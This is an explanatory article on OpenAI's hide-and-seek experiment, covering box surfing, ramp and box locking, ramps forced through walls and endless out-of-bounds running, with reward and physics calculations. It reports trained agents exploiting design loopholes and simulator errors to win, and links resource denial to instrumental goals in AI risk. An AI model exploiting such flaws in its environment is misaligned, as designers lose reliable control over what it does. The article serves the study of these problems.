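# Box surfing and tool locking in OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment: simulator exploits and resource denial

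## The game, its rewards and the six strategies

In 2019 researchers at the artificial intelligence company OpenAI trained two teams of simulated agents to play hide-and-seek in an arena with movable boxes and ramps. Late in training the seekers climbed onto boxes and rode them over the walls of the hiders' shelters. The hiders locked ramps and boxes in place so that the seekers could not use them. The agents learned both behaviours by trial and error, without being programmed to do either. The researchers rewarded the hiders for staying out of sight and the seekers for keeping a hider in view. Bowen Baker and six colleagues described the experiment in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019).

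Box surfing, the researchers' name for the seekers' trick, is an exploit, meaning a behaviour that succeeds through an unintended flaw or omission in the environment. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) includes it in a collection of 26 accounts of machine-learning systems that surprised their makers, and separates it from cases in which the reward measured the wrong thing. OpenAI's researchers rewarded seekers for finding hiders, and the surfing seekers did find them, but through a weakness in the arena. Locking is resource denial, which means making something useful unavailable to another agent, whether or not one uses it oneself. It also resembles an instrumental goal, which an agent pursues because it helps to reach another goal. Some writers on AI risk expect agents with very different final goals to share instrumental goals, such as control over resources.

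### The arena and the three actions

Each game takes place on a square floor inside MuJoCo, a physics engine that computes how solid bodies move and collide. Each team has one to three agents. The arena holds three to nine boxes and two ramps. The program generates the fixed walls and rooms at random, so moves that work in one layout may be useless in the next.

An agent can move by applying a force to its own body, grab a box or a ramp and take it along, and lock an object in place until someone on the same team unlocks it. Both teams have all three actions, although Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools* mentions locking only for the hiders. Seekers therefore can't move a ramp that a hider has locked until a hider unlocks it. The boxes are too high to climb from the floor, as Quanta Magazine also notes, so a seeker who wants to get on top of anything has to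 start from one of the two ramps.

Each agent receives a description of its surroundings rather than camera images, and other agents and objects appear in it only when they are in front of the agent and in its line of sight. Each agent also has its own memory and chooses its actions independently of its teammates.

### What the researchers rewarded

An episode (one complete game) lasts 240 steps. The first 96 are the preparation phase, when the seekers cannot move and nobody receives any reward. The hiders can use this time to run, build or tamper with whatever the seekers might need later.

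In each of the remaining 144 steps, every hider receives +1 if all the hiders are out of the seekers' sight and −1 if a seeker can see any of them. Each seeker receives the opposite reward. A concealed hider therefore still loses a point whenever a seeker can see a teammate. If all the hiders stay concealed throughout, each finishes with 144 points, and if any of them are in view for half of the steps, each finishes with zero. The only exception to these opposite rewards is a penalty of −10 for an agent that strays too far outside the play area, which OpenAI added to keep behaviour within "a reasonable space".

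The reward does not depend directly on boxes or ramps, so the agents learned to use objects because doing so changed whether seekers could see hiders. A hider that stays hidden behind a fixed wall and touches nothing scores as well as one that builds a fort, and a seeker gets the same +1 whether it spots a hider from the floor or from the top of a box.

### How the agents learned

The agents were trained by reinforcement learning. An agent acts and receives a number as its reward. A training algorithm then adjusts the agent's policy, the rule that turns its observations into a choice of action, so that actions which led to more reward become more likely. Dharna and colleagues give the example of a cleaning robot that earns positive reward for bringing a mug closer to the sink and negative reward for breaking it. In hide-and-seek, the policy is a neural network, and its choices are close to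 random at first.

OpenAI trained the players with Proximal Policy Optimization, a standard algorithm that limits how far a single update can shift the policy. During training, another network estimates future reward using information about objects and agents the player cannot see, but the player acts without that information. OpenAI had already used the same algorithm and infrastructure for OpenAI Five, its system for the computer game Dota 2. Wojciech Jaśkowski, a computer scientist at the Swiss firm Nnaisense, told Quanta Magazine that he saw "no groundbreaking methods here". His complaint about novelty is fair, and the use of standard methods also means that the surfing and locking can be explained without an exotic technique.

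Rewards that arrive late count for a little less than rewards that arrive at once. This is discounting, and it works by multiplying each reward by a factor γ (gamma) for every step of delay, so that the total which training tries to raise is

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. Baker and colleagues set γ to 0.998. Viewed from the first step of an episode, the first rewarded step lies 96 steps ahead and keeps 0.998⁹⁶, or about 83%, of its value. The last step of the game keeps about 62%. With γ at 0.9 that first reward would shrink to less than a twenty-thousandth, and training would give a hider almost no push towards starting on a fort, or locking a ramp, at the beginning of the preparation phase. The choice of 0.998 is therefore part of why preparation pays at all.

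Both teams learned at the same time through self-play, in which agents improve by playing against copies of themselves. Each agent's opponents are never much better or worse than it is, and they keep improving. Once the hiders can shut themselves in, chasing well no longer earns a seeker reward, and it can earn more only by learning to get past a wall. When it does, the walls no longer protect the hiders. The paper's title refers to this process as an autocurriculum, in which each team's progress creates the other's next task without anyone designing the sequence.

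There is some evidence that competition gave the agents a purpose in handling objects. OpenAI also trained agents in the same environment that were rewarded instead for reaching situations they had seldom visited before. Those agents moved boxes too, but seemingly without purpose, and the more detail the researchers included in the definition of a "situation", the less meaningful the agents' use of objects appeared. This comparison is only suggestive because it relies on human judgements of the behaviour. It does fit the reward scheme, since locking a box is useful only if another agent would otherwise use it.

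### The six stages

Baker and colleagues distinguish six stages, each beginning when one team finds an answer to what the other has been doing.

| Stage | What changes | Approximate onset, in episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Chasing | Hiders run away and seekers pursue them | Early in training |
| Forts | Hiders use boxes and existing walls to close themselves in | 25 million |
| Ramp use | Seekers push a ramp against the shelter, climb it and jump in | 100 million (75 million after forts) |
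| Ramp defence | Hiders move the ramps away and lock them before the seekers can use them | 110 million (10 million after ramp use) |
| Box surfing | Seekers climb from a locked ramp onto an unlocked box and ride it to the shelter | 380 million |
| Surf defence | Hiders lock the unused boxes as well as the ramps | 458 million |

These onsets are approximate. Adding up the intervals puts ramp defence at 110 million episodes, but Baker and colleagues give 132.3 million, about a fifth more, when they discuss the scale of training. The figure for surf defence comes from Quanta Magazine, which also puts the start of box surfing at almost 390 million games, slightly later than the paper does. These discrepancies don't change the order of the stages, but small differences between the numbers are not meaningful.

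Hiders needed about 10 million episodes to learn to counter the seekers' use of ramps, whereas seekers needed about 270 million to get past the locked ramps, more than twice the training that had produced the first four stages together. The researchers expected those four stages. According to Quanta Magazine, they suspected after ramp defence that the program had run its course, and Baker said of box surfing that "we were not expecting that to happen". Had they stopped there, they would have missed box surfing and published a game that hiders win by locking the ramps away. How far a run gets also depends on the batch size, the amount of experience used in each policy update. In OpenAI's tests, runs with the two smallest batch sizes never reached ramp defence within their allotted episodes. The timeline therefore describes what this environment produced under a particular and very large training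 budget, and other agents need not follow it.

Mei, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *SRL*, built a system for distributing reinforcement learning over thousands of processors and used hide-and-seek as one of its tests. They report that it reached the same solution as OpenAI's in-house system, up to five times faster. This is a useful check because the team, mostly at Tsinghua University, wrote its own training software, but it is not fully independent, since Yi Wu is also an author of OpenAI's paper. The stages the team lists end with the locking of ramps, so the replication supports the first four stages better than the last two.

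In the more recent *AgentGarten* (2026), a group called MirroS tested a variant of hide-and-seek with an agent built on a pretrained model that had already learned a lot about objects and tools from the web. One hider prepares the scene and then hands over to one seeker. Both see only generated first-person images, act by writing short Python programs, and after every round of five games write down lessons for the next round. Hiders were building shelters by round 4 (about 20 games), and seekers were crossing walls with a ramp by round 10 (about 50 games). OpenAI's agents had needed 25 million and 100 million games, respectively.

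The MirroS researchers warn against reading those figures as a ratio of efficiency. OpenAI's agents began with random networks and had to discover that a ramp is good for climbing, while the pretrained agents only had to turn that knowledge into working movements. Shelters again came before ramps, even though the pretrained agents learn in an entirely different way. This hints that the order depends more on the game than on the training method, since a ramp is of little use to a seeker until a wall stands between it and a hider. However, one recorded run is weak evidence for this, and the milestones that the group compares stop at ramp use, before either side has any reason to lock a ramp or ride a box.

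## Box surfing, ramp launching and running out of bounds

Before the hiders learned surf defence, they left spare boxes unlocked, so a seeker could box surf even when the shelter was finished and both ramps were locked. The seeker could not get through the walls or move a ramp to them, but it could still climb a locked ramp. Being high up was of little use at the ramp itself, so the seeker moved onto a box and crossed the arena on top of it.

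### From the locked ramp to the shelter

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* shows box surfing in a series of snapshots from one episode. During the preparation phase, a single hider locks both ramps and shuts itself into a fort made of two boxes and an interior wall. When the game begins, the seeker drags a square box next to one of the locked ramps, climbs the ramp and jumps onto the box. It then grabs the box beneath it and pushes itself towards the fort, and the box slides along with it. At the edge of the fort, the seeker jumps inside.

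Box surfing works only because an agent can move and grab in the same time step. Grabbing binds the agent to the nearest object for as long as the agent keeps the action on. The simulator uses a kind of weld to hold the object at the distance and angle it had when the grab began. The weld can hold a box underneath the agent as well as one beside it, as surfing shows.

The long detour doesn't hurt the seeker's score, because a seeker loses a point per step wherever it goes while every hider is out of sight. If it reaches the fort with 50 steps left and keeps the hider in view until the end, it finishes on −44 instead of −144. It may not have to jump in, because a seeker on a box can look over walls while it moves, as Quanta Magazine points out.

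The seekers needed about 270 million episodes after ramp defence to discover box surfing, even though they could already drag objects and climb ramps. A possible explanation is that the separate parts of the trick earn no reward. Fetching a box to the edge of the arena usually takes the seeker away from the hiders, and standing on a box beside a distant ramp gains it little. Training can reinforce the sequence only after a seeker has completed most of it by chance and seen a hider. Baker and colleagues make a similar point about tool use in general, but they did not test this explanation for surfing.

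Surfing is by far the best documented of the behaviours in this section. Baker and colleagues chart the six stages over three independent training runs and report a slight rise in box movement after the preparation phase, as seekers learned to surf. That rise would be weak evidence alone, since boxes can move for many reasons, but the snapshots show the surfing itself. All six stages also appeared, more slowly, when each agent had its own neural network instead of sharing one. The arena mattered more, since no run without walls got past the fourth stage, ramp defence, while runs with randomly placed walls reached all six even with one agent on each side.

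### Why the box moves

The move action applies a horizontal force to the agent's body and a twist that turns it. The agents are spheres without legs, so this force stands in for walking. A person walks by pushing backwards on the floor, which pushes the person forwards. The simulation applies the forward push directly, even when the agent isn't touching the ground.

Suppose that a seeker of mass m stands on a box of mass M, grips it, and applies a force F to itself. Ignore friction. The grip makes the two move as one body, and the force comes from outside that body, so Newton's second law gives

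F = (m + M)a, and therefore a = F/(m + M),

where a is the acceleration of seeker and box together. If the box had three times the seeker's mass, the pair would pick up speed at a quarter of the rate of the seeker alone. The same equation describes a seeker that stands on the floor and drags the box along. In the simulation, then, riding a box is hardly different from dragging it. Friction would slow the ride slightly more, because the rider's weight presses the box against the floor.

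A real rider has no such outside force. If she pulls on the box with a force P, the box pulls back on her with an equal force in the opposite direction. For the pair as a whole the sum is

P − P = 0 = (m + M)a,

so a is zero and they stay where they are. She could walk forwards along the top, but the box would slide backwards under her, and both would stop as soon as she stopped. With friction, a person can in fact hitch a crate along by lurching on it, but then the floor is supplying the outside force.

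The simulation leaves out the backward push that goes with every step. This makes no visible difference on the ground, since the floor would not have moved anyway. But it matters on a loose box, because a backward push of F on the box would cancel the forward push of F on the seeker. The omission had no obvious effect while the agents only ran and chased, which may be part of why the designers did not anticipate surfing.

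Box surfing is also slightly awkward to fix. Letting agents push themselves only while touching the floor would end surfing, but it would also leave a seeker without power halfway up a ramp. Requiring them to touch any surface would change nothing, since a surfing seeker is touching the box. The physically correct fix is to apply the opposite force to whatever the agent is standing on. A seeker could still climb a locked ramp, because the ramp would stay put, but a loose box would no longer carry a seeker standing on it.

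### Whether surfing is a bug in the physics simulator

Dharna and colleagues describe surfing as the exploitation of "a bug in the physics simulator", but they also quote OpenAI's explanation, which attributes it to the agents' "actuation mechanism", or how the agents move themselves. They insert "[in MuJoCo]" into the quotation, which places the mechanism in the physics engine, whereas OpenAI's sentence refers only to the agents. Baker and colleagues also name the movement action as the cause.

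The calculation above supports OpenAI's version. Given an outside force on the seeker and a firm grip between seeker and box, F/(m + M) is the correct acceleration, and a flawless physics engine would produce it too. The unrealistic part is the game's rule that applies this force to an agent standing on a box. Surfing is therefore a design loophole, an exploit permitted by a rule the designers wrote. Hiders exploit a simulator error instead when they force a ramp through a wall, because that relies on inaccurate physics calculations.

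Dharna and colleagues may be using "simulator" to mean the whole artificial world. They introduce the case as one of weaknesses in the simulator's "physics setup and implementation", and letting agents push themselves without anything to push against is certainly a weakness in the setup. If so, much of the disagreement is about words. But they also describe the agents as exploiting bugs in the code of a hand-engineered physics engine, which seems wrong for surfing. The difference would matter to anyone who wanted to stop surfing, because changing the move action would end it, while more accurate collision calculations would not.

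Press accounts differed in much the same way. Hinchliffe's *AI breaks simulated laws of physics to win at hide and seek* gives box surfing as its example, but the surfing seekers obeyed the simulated laws exactly. They escaped a real-world law, that every push has an equal push in return, because the simulation did not apply it to the agents' own movement. VentureBeat's *OpenAI and DeepMind teach AI to work as a team* is more accurate, explaining that the play space allowed seekers to move with a box without touching the ground. Benson's *Scientists have created A.I. bots that can use tools and play hide-and-seek* lists surfing among the ordinary moves and countermoves and uses "glitches" only for cases such as pushing ramps out through the walls.

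### A stage of strategy and an unwanted behaviour

Baker and colleagues present surfing in two ways. In their results, it is the fifth of six stages of emergent strategy, and so part of their evidence that competition keeps producing new skills. In their closing discussion, it is the first example of agents exploiting "small inaccuracies in the design of the environment", and they call for research into generating environments without "these unwanted behaviors". The same sentence lists inaccuracies of the physics simulation separately, which is a further sign that they did not blame the physics engine for surfing.

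These descriptions are compatible. A behaviour counts as a stage if it is new and puts pressure on the other team to adapt. Surfing was new, and the hiders responded by locking the boxes. However, the loophole weakens the main result, because two of the six stages, surfing and surf defence, depend on it. If the move action had been corrected, the game would presumably have stopped developing at ramp defence, unless the seekers had found another way in.

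Surfing also fits poorly with the claim that competition leads to "human-relevant" skills. A person might plan to bring a box to a ramp in order to step onto it, but no person could then ride the box away by pushing on themselves. Dharna and colleagues report that the designers were hoping for inventive strategies that human players might try, without exploiting flaws in the physics.

The researchers had thought that locking the ramps at the edge of the arena took away the seekers' only tool. "We were probably the most surprised to see box surfing emerge," Baker told Benson. He told Quanta Magazine that it was exciting when it happened. OpenAI wrote in its announcement that the agents had developed some strategies "we did not know our environment supported".

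The researchers had designed the game and knew that agents could climb a locked ramp, that a grab would hold a nearby box, and that the move action worked even when an agent wasn't touching the ground. They were surprised because they hadn't foreseen agents using all of these together. Baker's excitement is understandable in a project meant to find out how far competition would take the agents, though it seems slightly at odds with the word "unwanted".

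### Launching off a ramp

There is much less evidence for ramp launching. Packt Hub, a programming book publisher's news site, reproduced a list of four surprising behaviours that OpenAI released with the research. Three are box surfing, endless running and hiders removing ramps. The fourth is ramp launching, in which seekers learned that charging at a wall with a ramp at the right angle could throw them into the air.

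Baker and colleagues do not describe launching in their paper, although their general remark about agents exploiting inaccuracies in the physics may cover it. Dharna and colleagues quote OpenAI on surfing and on the removal of ramps, but not on launching. The Packt Hub entries on surfing and ramp removal agree with those quotations, so there is little reason to doubt that its launching entry is genuine too. That entry establishes that OpenAI saw launching happen, but not how often seekers did it, how high they went, or whether it ever won them a game.

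The cause is uncertain as well. An agent can push itself only horizontally, so the upward push has to come from contact with the ramp or the wall. Some of this would be ordinary physics. A body that leaves the top of a ramp at speed v, on a slope of angle θ, has an upward speed of v sin θ, and a short hop therefore requires no error. Energy sets a limit, though. If the ramp stays still, a seeker of mass m that arrives with speed v, and goes on pushing itself with force F over a further horizontal distance d, can rise at most to the height h given by

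mgh = ½mv² + Fd,

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. A seeker that flew higher would have gained energy from a faulty collision calculation, and launching would then be a simulator error. One that stayed below the limit might only have been making good use of a slope. The published accounts give no speeds or heights with which to check. OpenAI's list does call the trick "ramp exploitation", the same label it gives to the hiders' removal of ramps, which relied on faulty contact physics. A simulator error therefore seems the likelier explanation, but a shared label is not much to go on.

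### Running away with a box

In early versions of the game, the floor had no edge. According to Dharna and colleagues, hiders used their head start to grab a wall and then ran backwards, away from the seekers, holding it in front of themselves to block the view. Baker and colleagues also mention hiders running away from the environment while shielding themselves with boxes, and OpenAI's list in Packt Hub describes hiders that take a box and run with it endlessly. Endless running is therefore better documented than ramp launching, because several accounts come from people who were involved or in touch with those who were, but there are no measurements of it.

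The walls in the published game do not move, so the "wall" that Dharna and colleagues mention was probably one of the elongated boxes, of which every game contains at least three. They also write that the hiders would always win this way, whereas OpenAI writes in its list that hiders learned to do it only "in rare cases". Both may be right, if hiders seldom learned the strategy but seekers could never counter it.

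The hider is slower with a box than without one, so it may seem strange that the seekers could not simply catch up and look behind the shield. The head start goes a long way towards explaining it. Running "for ever" only means running until the episode ends, and in the published game the hiders can move for all 240 steps and the seekers for only the last 144. Assume that both start from the same place, push in the same direction throughout and meet no friction. The distance each covers is half its acceleration times the square of its time, so the hider is still ahead at the end if

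240² × F/(m + M) > 144² × F/m.

This holds whenever M is less than about 1.78m, so on these assumptions a hider could tow a box 1.75 times its own weight without being caught. The true limit would be different, because real runs involve friction and the hider has to fetch the box first, but the calculation shows how much a head start helps on a floor without an edge.

Endless running is also a design loophole, because the rules set no limit on where the agents could go. It doesn't depend on bad physics or on the peculiarity that makes surfing possible, since a hider on the ground can drag a box realistically.

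OpenAI closed the out-of-bounds exploit with a −10 penalty for leaving the play area, an 18-metre square. If the penalty applies at every step outside, a hider there gets 1 − 10 = −9 per step even when hidden, which is worse than the −1 it gets for being seen inside the square. Dharna and colleagues say that the researchers also put walls around the play area and that the penalty depended on how far an agent had strayed, but Baker and colleagues give a fixed amount. In a simpler version of the game with a single fixed room, OpenAI also penalised agents for taking objects outside the play area.

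The penalty gave hiders a reason to stay in bounds, but they still used boxes as portable cover. Baker and colleagues trained one hider against one seeker in arenas without walls, while still varying all starting positions. The hiders again ran away behind boxes, and training never got beyond two stages. The same one-against-one game with random walls went through all six stages.

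## How hiders deny seekers the ramps and boxes by locking them

The −10 penalty stopped hiders from winning by leaving the arena. Inside the arena, they relied on forts, which keep seekers out only as long as seekers can't get above the walls. Ramp defence and surf defence both stop seekers from getting above the walls, and hiders carry out both during the preparation phase, while seekers cannot move.

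### Ramp defence

In one episode from the snapshots in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, the hiders drag the ramps away and lock them before the preparation phase ends. They then build their fort at a safe distance, and the seekers never get in. Mei and colleagues report that hiders in their replication also dealt with the ramps before building a shelter.

Hiders have to both move the ramps away and lock them to keep seekers out of the fort. A lock fixes a ramp in place but doesn't stop anyone from climbing it, so seekers could still use a ramp locked beside the fort to get in. If hiders moved a ramp away without locking it, a seeker could drag it back. Seekers can't use a distant, locked ramp to enter the fort, at least until they learn to step from it onto an unlocked box.

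A hider can lock only objects that are close by and in front of it, so it has to go to each ramp in turn. Once a ramp is locked, the hiders don't have to guard it, because seekers cannot undo a hider's lock. The hiders can then shut themselves in for the rest of the game.

### Surf defence and the two uses of a lock

In surf defence, hiders lock the boxes as well as the ramps. The snapshots show them locking all the ramps and boxes during the preparation phase and building a fort out of three boxes. Baker and colleagues write in one place that hiders lock all the boxes before building, and in another that they lock all the unused ones. The difference hardly matters, since hiders can unlock their own boxes when they need one for a wall.

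Hiders had been locking boxes as walls ever since they learned to build forts, more than 400 million episodes earlier. One way to distinguish this from locking boxes to deny them to seekers is to imagine the game without the box. Hiders would be worse off without a box from the fort, because its absence would leave a gap. They would lose nothing if a spare box on the far side of the arena were gone, and they would save the time it takes to lock it.

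When hiders lock a box in place as a wall of their fort, they also deny it to the seekers, who could otherwise pull the fort apart. This counts as resource denial in the broad sense, but the hiders are using the box themselves. They gain from locking the ramps and spare boxes only because the seekers then can't use them.

Surf defence is also harder to complete than ramp defence. There are only two ramps, but there may be half a dozen spare boxes, and a seeker needs just one of them. If hiders have an independent 90% chance of locking each of six spare boxes, they lock all six in only 0.9⁶, or about 53%, of games. Locking only some of the boxes still helps, because a seeker has to find a loose one and bring it to a ramp. Even so, the difficulty of locking every box may help explain why hiders took much longer to counter box surfing than to counter ramp use.

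### What the locking counts measure

Baker and colleagues tracked these changes over three training runs by counting the boxes and ramps that were locked at the end of the preparation phase and at the end of the episode. When the hiders learned to build forts, they began to move and lock boxes much more during preparation. The number of boxes they locked during preparation rose again when they learned surf defence.

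The count includes both boxes used as walls and spare boxes, so the first rise is weak evidence of denial. The second rise is better evidence because it came after the hiders had learned to build forts and the seekers had started to surf. Together with the snapshots, it is fairly strong evidence that hiders were locking boxes they had no use for.

Locked ramps are easier to interpret than locked boxes, since the hiders build their forts from boxes and existing walls. Mei and colleagues measure progress by the number of ramps locked during preparation. *AutoDIME* (Kanitscheider and Edwards, 2022), a later OpenAI study of how to choose training environments, instead measures how far the ramp moves during preparation. That suits its version of the game, in which hiders drag the ramp into their room, but it is a weaker measure. Baker and colleagues warn that such movement figures don't show direction,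 so a ramp dragged towards the fort would count as much as one dragged away.

### Learning to prepare without a reward

A hider that locks a ramp during the preparation phase gets nothing for it at the time. Suppose that a fort holds for all 144 rewarded steps. Each hider then finishes with +144. If a seeker breaches the same fort after 40 rewarded steps and keeps a hider in view from then on, each hider finishes with

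40 − 104 = −64.

The hiders lose 208 points from the breach. If locking the ramps would have prevented it, locking is worth 208p points on average, where p is the probability of a breach without the locks. Before the seekers learned to use ramps, p was close to zero, so locking earned almost no extra reward for training to reinforce. Once the seekers were climbing in regularly, locking was worth a large part of the whole score.

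Discounting at γ = 0.998 modestly reduces the difference in return between a fort that holds and one that falls, from 208 to 143. At the first step of preparation, the fort that holds is worth about +103 and the one that falls about −40.

The harder part is working out which of the hider's many actions deserve the credit. OpenAI's training method scores each action by how much better things went than expected. It uses a value function, a network that estimates the future reward V(s) from the current state s of the game. At each step it calculates

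δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ),

which is positive if the step brought more reward, or better prospects, than the previous estimate had allowed for. The score for an action then adds up this and the later differences, with shrinking weights:

Aₜ = δₜ + (γλ)δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

Baker and colleagues set λ (lambda) to 0.95, so each step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by about 0.948, and the weight halves roughly every 13 steps. A reward that arrives 96 steps after an action has a weight of 0.6% in that action's score.

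Almost all the credit for early preparation must therefore come through the value function. Suppose that, early in preparation, the network assigns equal probability to a breach, worth −40, and a successful defence, worth +103. Its estimate is then about 32. A hider locks the last ramp, and the network, trained on many games with locked ramps, now predicts that the fort will hold. The estimate rises to about 103, so the lock earns roughly 71 points of credit long before anyone has received a reward.

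The value function matters even more because of how OpenAI divided up the games. A game lasts 240 steps, but the researchers cut play into windows of 160 steps for these calculations. If the windows follow one another without gaps, the first 80 steps of every second game fall into a window that ends before that game's first reward. For those steps, only the value function indicates whether the preparation was any good.

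OpenAI tested a version in which the value function received only the agent's own observations. With the same amount of computation, the agents never progressed past ramp use. Baker and colleagues call the normal version's access to hidden objects critical at the scale they used. The calculation above suggests why. A hider shut in its fort cannot see whether the ramps are still far away, so a value function with the same restricted view predicts less accurately whether the fort will hold and gives less reliable credit for locking. This explanation is an inference, since the experiment shows only that the restricted version stopped progressing earlier.

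Kanitscheider and Edwards report that when a new skill appears in hide-and-seek, the value estimates change quickly in most situations, but the agents' choices often change substantially only at a few key moments, such as when an agent picks up a ramp. They describe this observation as anecdotal.

### The first successful lock

The value function can learn that a locked ramp is an advantage only after training on some games in which hiders moved or locked the ramps, which they first do by chance. Kanitscheider and Edwards made such accidents less likely by enlarging the arena of a simpler game, with one room in a corner, from 6 to 9 metres. When they placed the ramp and boxes at random, only 25% of training runs reached ramp defence. They then trained a second program, a "teacher", to choose the starting positions from which the agents seemed to have most to learn. With the two best ways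 of rewarding the teacher, 100% and 89% of runs reached ramp defence.

These percentages come from as few as eight runs per condition, but the gap is large. The agents' own rewards and the rules of the game were the same across conditions, so the gap suggests that the random version often failed because the agents seldom found the right moves.

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Accelerate Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Games with Subgame Curriculum Learning*, dealt with the same problem by starting some training games in the middle. Their method stores situations that the agents have already reached and returns to those in which the value estimates are changing fast or differ from one another. They illustrate the advantage with a toy game that rewards a player only for winning n rounds of rock-paper-scissors in a row. The experience needed for ordinary training grows like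 3ⁿ, because random play rarely reaches the last round. If training starts with the last round and works backwards, the experience needed grows only in proportion to n.

A hider gets the full benefit of ramp defence only after reaching a ramp, moving it, locking it and finishing the fort. In the one-room game, Chen and colleagues' method produced all four stages up to ramp defence with half the experience that ordinary self-play needed. That figure covers all four stages, so it doesn't show how much of the reduction came from ramp defence.

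### Dividing the work between hiders

The preparation phase gives hiders little time to lock everything. In an arena with nine boxes and two ramps, a lone hider trying to do so would have fewer than nine steps per object, including the time needed to reach each one and build a fort.

Baker and colleagues found that teams of two hiders locked 25% more boxes during preparation than a single hider, and teams of three locked 36% more. They take this as evidence that larger teams divide the labour. This evidence is not very strong on its own, because two hiders that ignored each other would probably also lock more boxes than one. The third hider adds much less than the second, perhaps because few easily reached boxes are left.

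The hiders' behaviour while building is more convincing evidence of cooperation. They often bring a box each to the construction site. In one episode of the one-room game, where the agents could not lock ramps, one hider pulled the ramp into the room while the other dragged a box out of a corner and passed it to its teammate. The shared reward encourages cooperation, since a hider gains from locking a ramp even if it threatens only a teammate.

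Team size also mattered in arenas without walls, where a fort must be built entirely from boxes. Training there did not get past the second stage with a lone hider, but it reached ramp defence with one to three agents on each side. More hiders can do more in the same 96 steps, which may be why forts and ramp defence became worthwhile with larger teams.

OpenAI also tried locks that only the agent who set them could undo, instead of locks that any teammate could undo. This change could drastically increase the experience needed for training. Baker and colleagues do not explain the effect, but early mistakes may have become harder to correct because a hider could no longer unlock and move a box that a teammate had locked in the wrong place.

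### Why the hiders' reward kept falling

The hiders' average reward kept falling after they discovered surf defence. Baker and colleagues think this is likely because teams of one or two hiders often run out of time before they lock every box. If the three team sizes are equally common, two-thirds of games have a team that small.

A hypothetical lone hider shows how tight the choice can be. If it ignores the spare boxes, a surfing seeker breaches the fort after 40 rewarded steps with probability p, and the hider scores 144 − 208p on average. If it locks all the boxes first, nobody can surf, but with probability q it fails to finish the fort and stays in view for the whole game, which gives an average of 144 − 288q. Locking first is better only if

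208p > 288q, or p > 1.38q.

If seekers breach half of the undefended forts, the hider should stop locking spare boxes once doing so would leave its fort unfinished in more than about 36% of games. A lone hider may therefore lose often even when it makes the best available choice, so a falling reward does not mean the hiders failed to learn.

Lack of time is only one explanation. The seekers may also have been getting better at surfing, which would lower hiders' rewards in teams of every size. Comparing rewards by team size would help separate the two explanations.

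Another of OpenAI's tests gives the time explanation mixed support. The researchers put trained agents into games with more objects than they had seen in training. With three or four ramps instead of two, the hiders' reward dropped gradually, as one would expect if each extra ramp takes time to secure. With more than nine boxes, however, it was "remarkably stable" and declined only slowly. If unlocked boxes were the hiders' main problem, extra boxes should have lowered the reward more. But extra boxes also make it more likely that building material is nearby, which may partly offset the harm.

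### How much training ramp defence needed

OpenAI's default run reached ramp defence after 132.3 million episodes, or 31.7 billion steps, in 34 hours. That is about 1,080 complete games per second. The rounder onset figures imply 110 million episodes. Ramp defence may have first appeared then and been well established by 132.3 million, but Baker and colleagues do not reconcile the two numbers.

The default batch contained 64,000 chunks of ten steps each, or 640,000 steps of experience. Training with larger batches reached ramp defence in fewer hours because it required fewer updates of the network. The number of episodes needed to reach ramp defence changed only marginally for batches down to 32,000 chunks. Training with batches of 16,000 or 8,000 chunks did not reach ramp defence. Baker and colleagues write that it "never converged", but these runs stopped at an episode limit, so it is unknown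 whether longer runs would have converged.

Random noise may explain the failures. The error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of independent samples, so an update from 16,000 chunks is about twice as noisy as one from 64,000, and an update from 8,000 is almost three times as noisy. If only a few games in a batch include a useful lock, that noise can easily hide their effect on the policy. Mei and colleagues also say that hide-and-seek requires an extremely large batch and give 320,000 steps as an example, which equals OpenAI's 32,000 chunks. But they took their training settings from OpenAI and do not report trying smaller batches in this game, so their figure is not independent evidence for the threshold.

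Network size also mattered. VentureBeat reported that increasing the network from 0.5 million to 5.8 million parameters (its adjustable numbers) made training 2.2 times as efficient in its use of experience. OpenAI's default network had 1.6 million parameters.

Mei and colleagues also doubled the area of the arena but kept the game the same length, so hiders had to search more ground for the ramps in the same preparation phase. With the same computing resources, hiders needed almost twice as much training time to learn to lock the ramps. Doubling the resources, to more than 15,000 processor cores, halved that time in one of their two hardware set-ups and made little difference in the other.

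## Ramps pushed through the wall, and what makes a behaviour an exploit

Besides locking ramps, the hiders learned to push a ramp into a corner of the arena at an angle that forced it through the outer wall, where no seeker could reach it. Dharna and colleagues add the detail about the corner and the angle in their own note, inserted into OpenAI's shorter statement that hiders "abuse the contact physics of MuJoCo". Benson, who interviewed Baker when the research came out, also describes ramps leaving through the outside walls "at certain angles". Neither account gives a number of games or places the trick in the six-stage timeline.

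Ramp removal relies on a simulator error, as box surfing does, because a solid ramp should not pass through a solid wall. It also denies the seekers a resource, as ramp defence does, because the hiders have no use for a ramp outside the arena and gain only from the seekers' lack of one. A behaviour can therefore be both an exploit and a form of denial, since "exploit" describes how it works and "denial" describes what it does to the other team.

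### How a ramp can get through a solid wall

OpenAI's description does not explain the fault in the contact physics, but it could come from a general weakness in how physics engines handle contact. These engines advance the simulation in short steps. At each step they check for solid bodies that overlap and apply a force to push them apart. In many engines this force grows with the depth of the overlap, like the force from a stiff spring at each point of contact.

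Suppose that hiders push a ramp against a wall with a total force F, that the ramp touches the wall at c points, and that each point acts like a spring of stiffness k. The ramp sinks into the wall until the springs balance the push, at a depth of

d = F/(ck).

Normally d is a tiny fraction of the wall's thickness, w. But if F reaches ckw, part of the ramp is already on the far side, and the engine may no longer push it back the way it came. A ramp lying flat against the wall and touching it at four points needs four times as much force to reach the far side as a ramp touching it with a single corner, which would explain why the angle mattered. This model is simplified, and it is unknown whether MuJoCo failed in this way.

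### Removal compared with locking

Removing a ramp denies it to the seekers more completely than locking it does, because seekers can still start surfing from a locked ramp. Hiders who removed both ramps would have left the seekers with no way up, and would not have needed to lock any spare boxes.

Yet seekers did learn to surf in the training runs charted in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, so the hiders in those runs cannot have routinely removed both ramps. Pushing ramps through the wall may have been too fiddly to repeat reliably in a 96-step preparation phase, whereas locking a ramp takes one action. OpenAI may also have seen this behaviour mainly in earlier versions of the arena.

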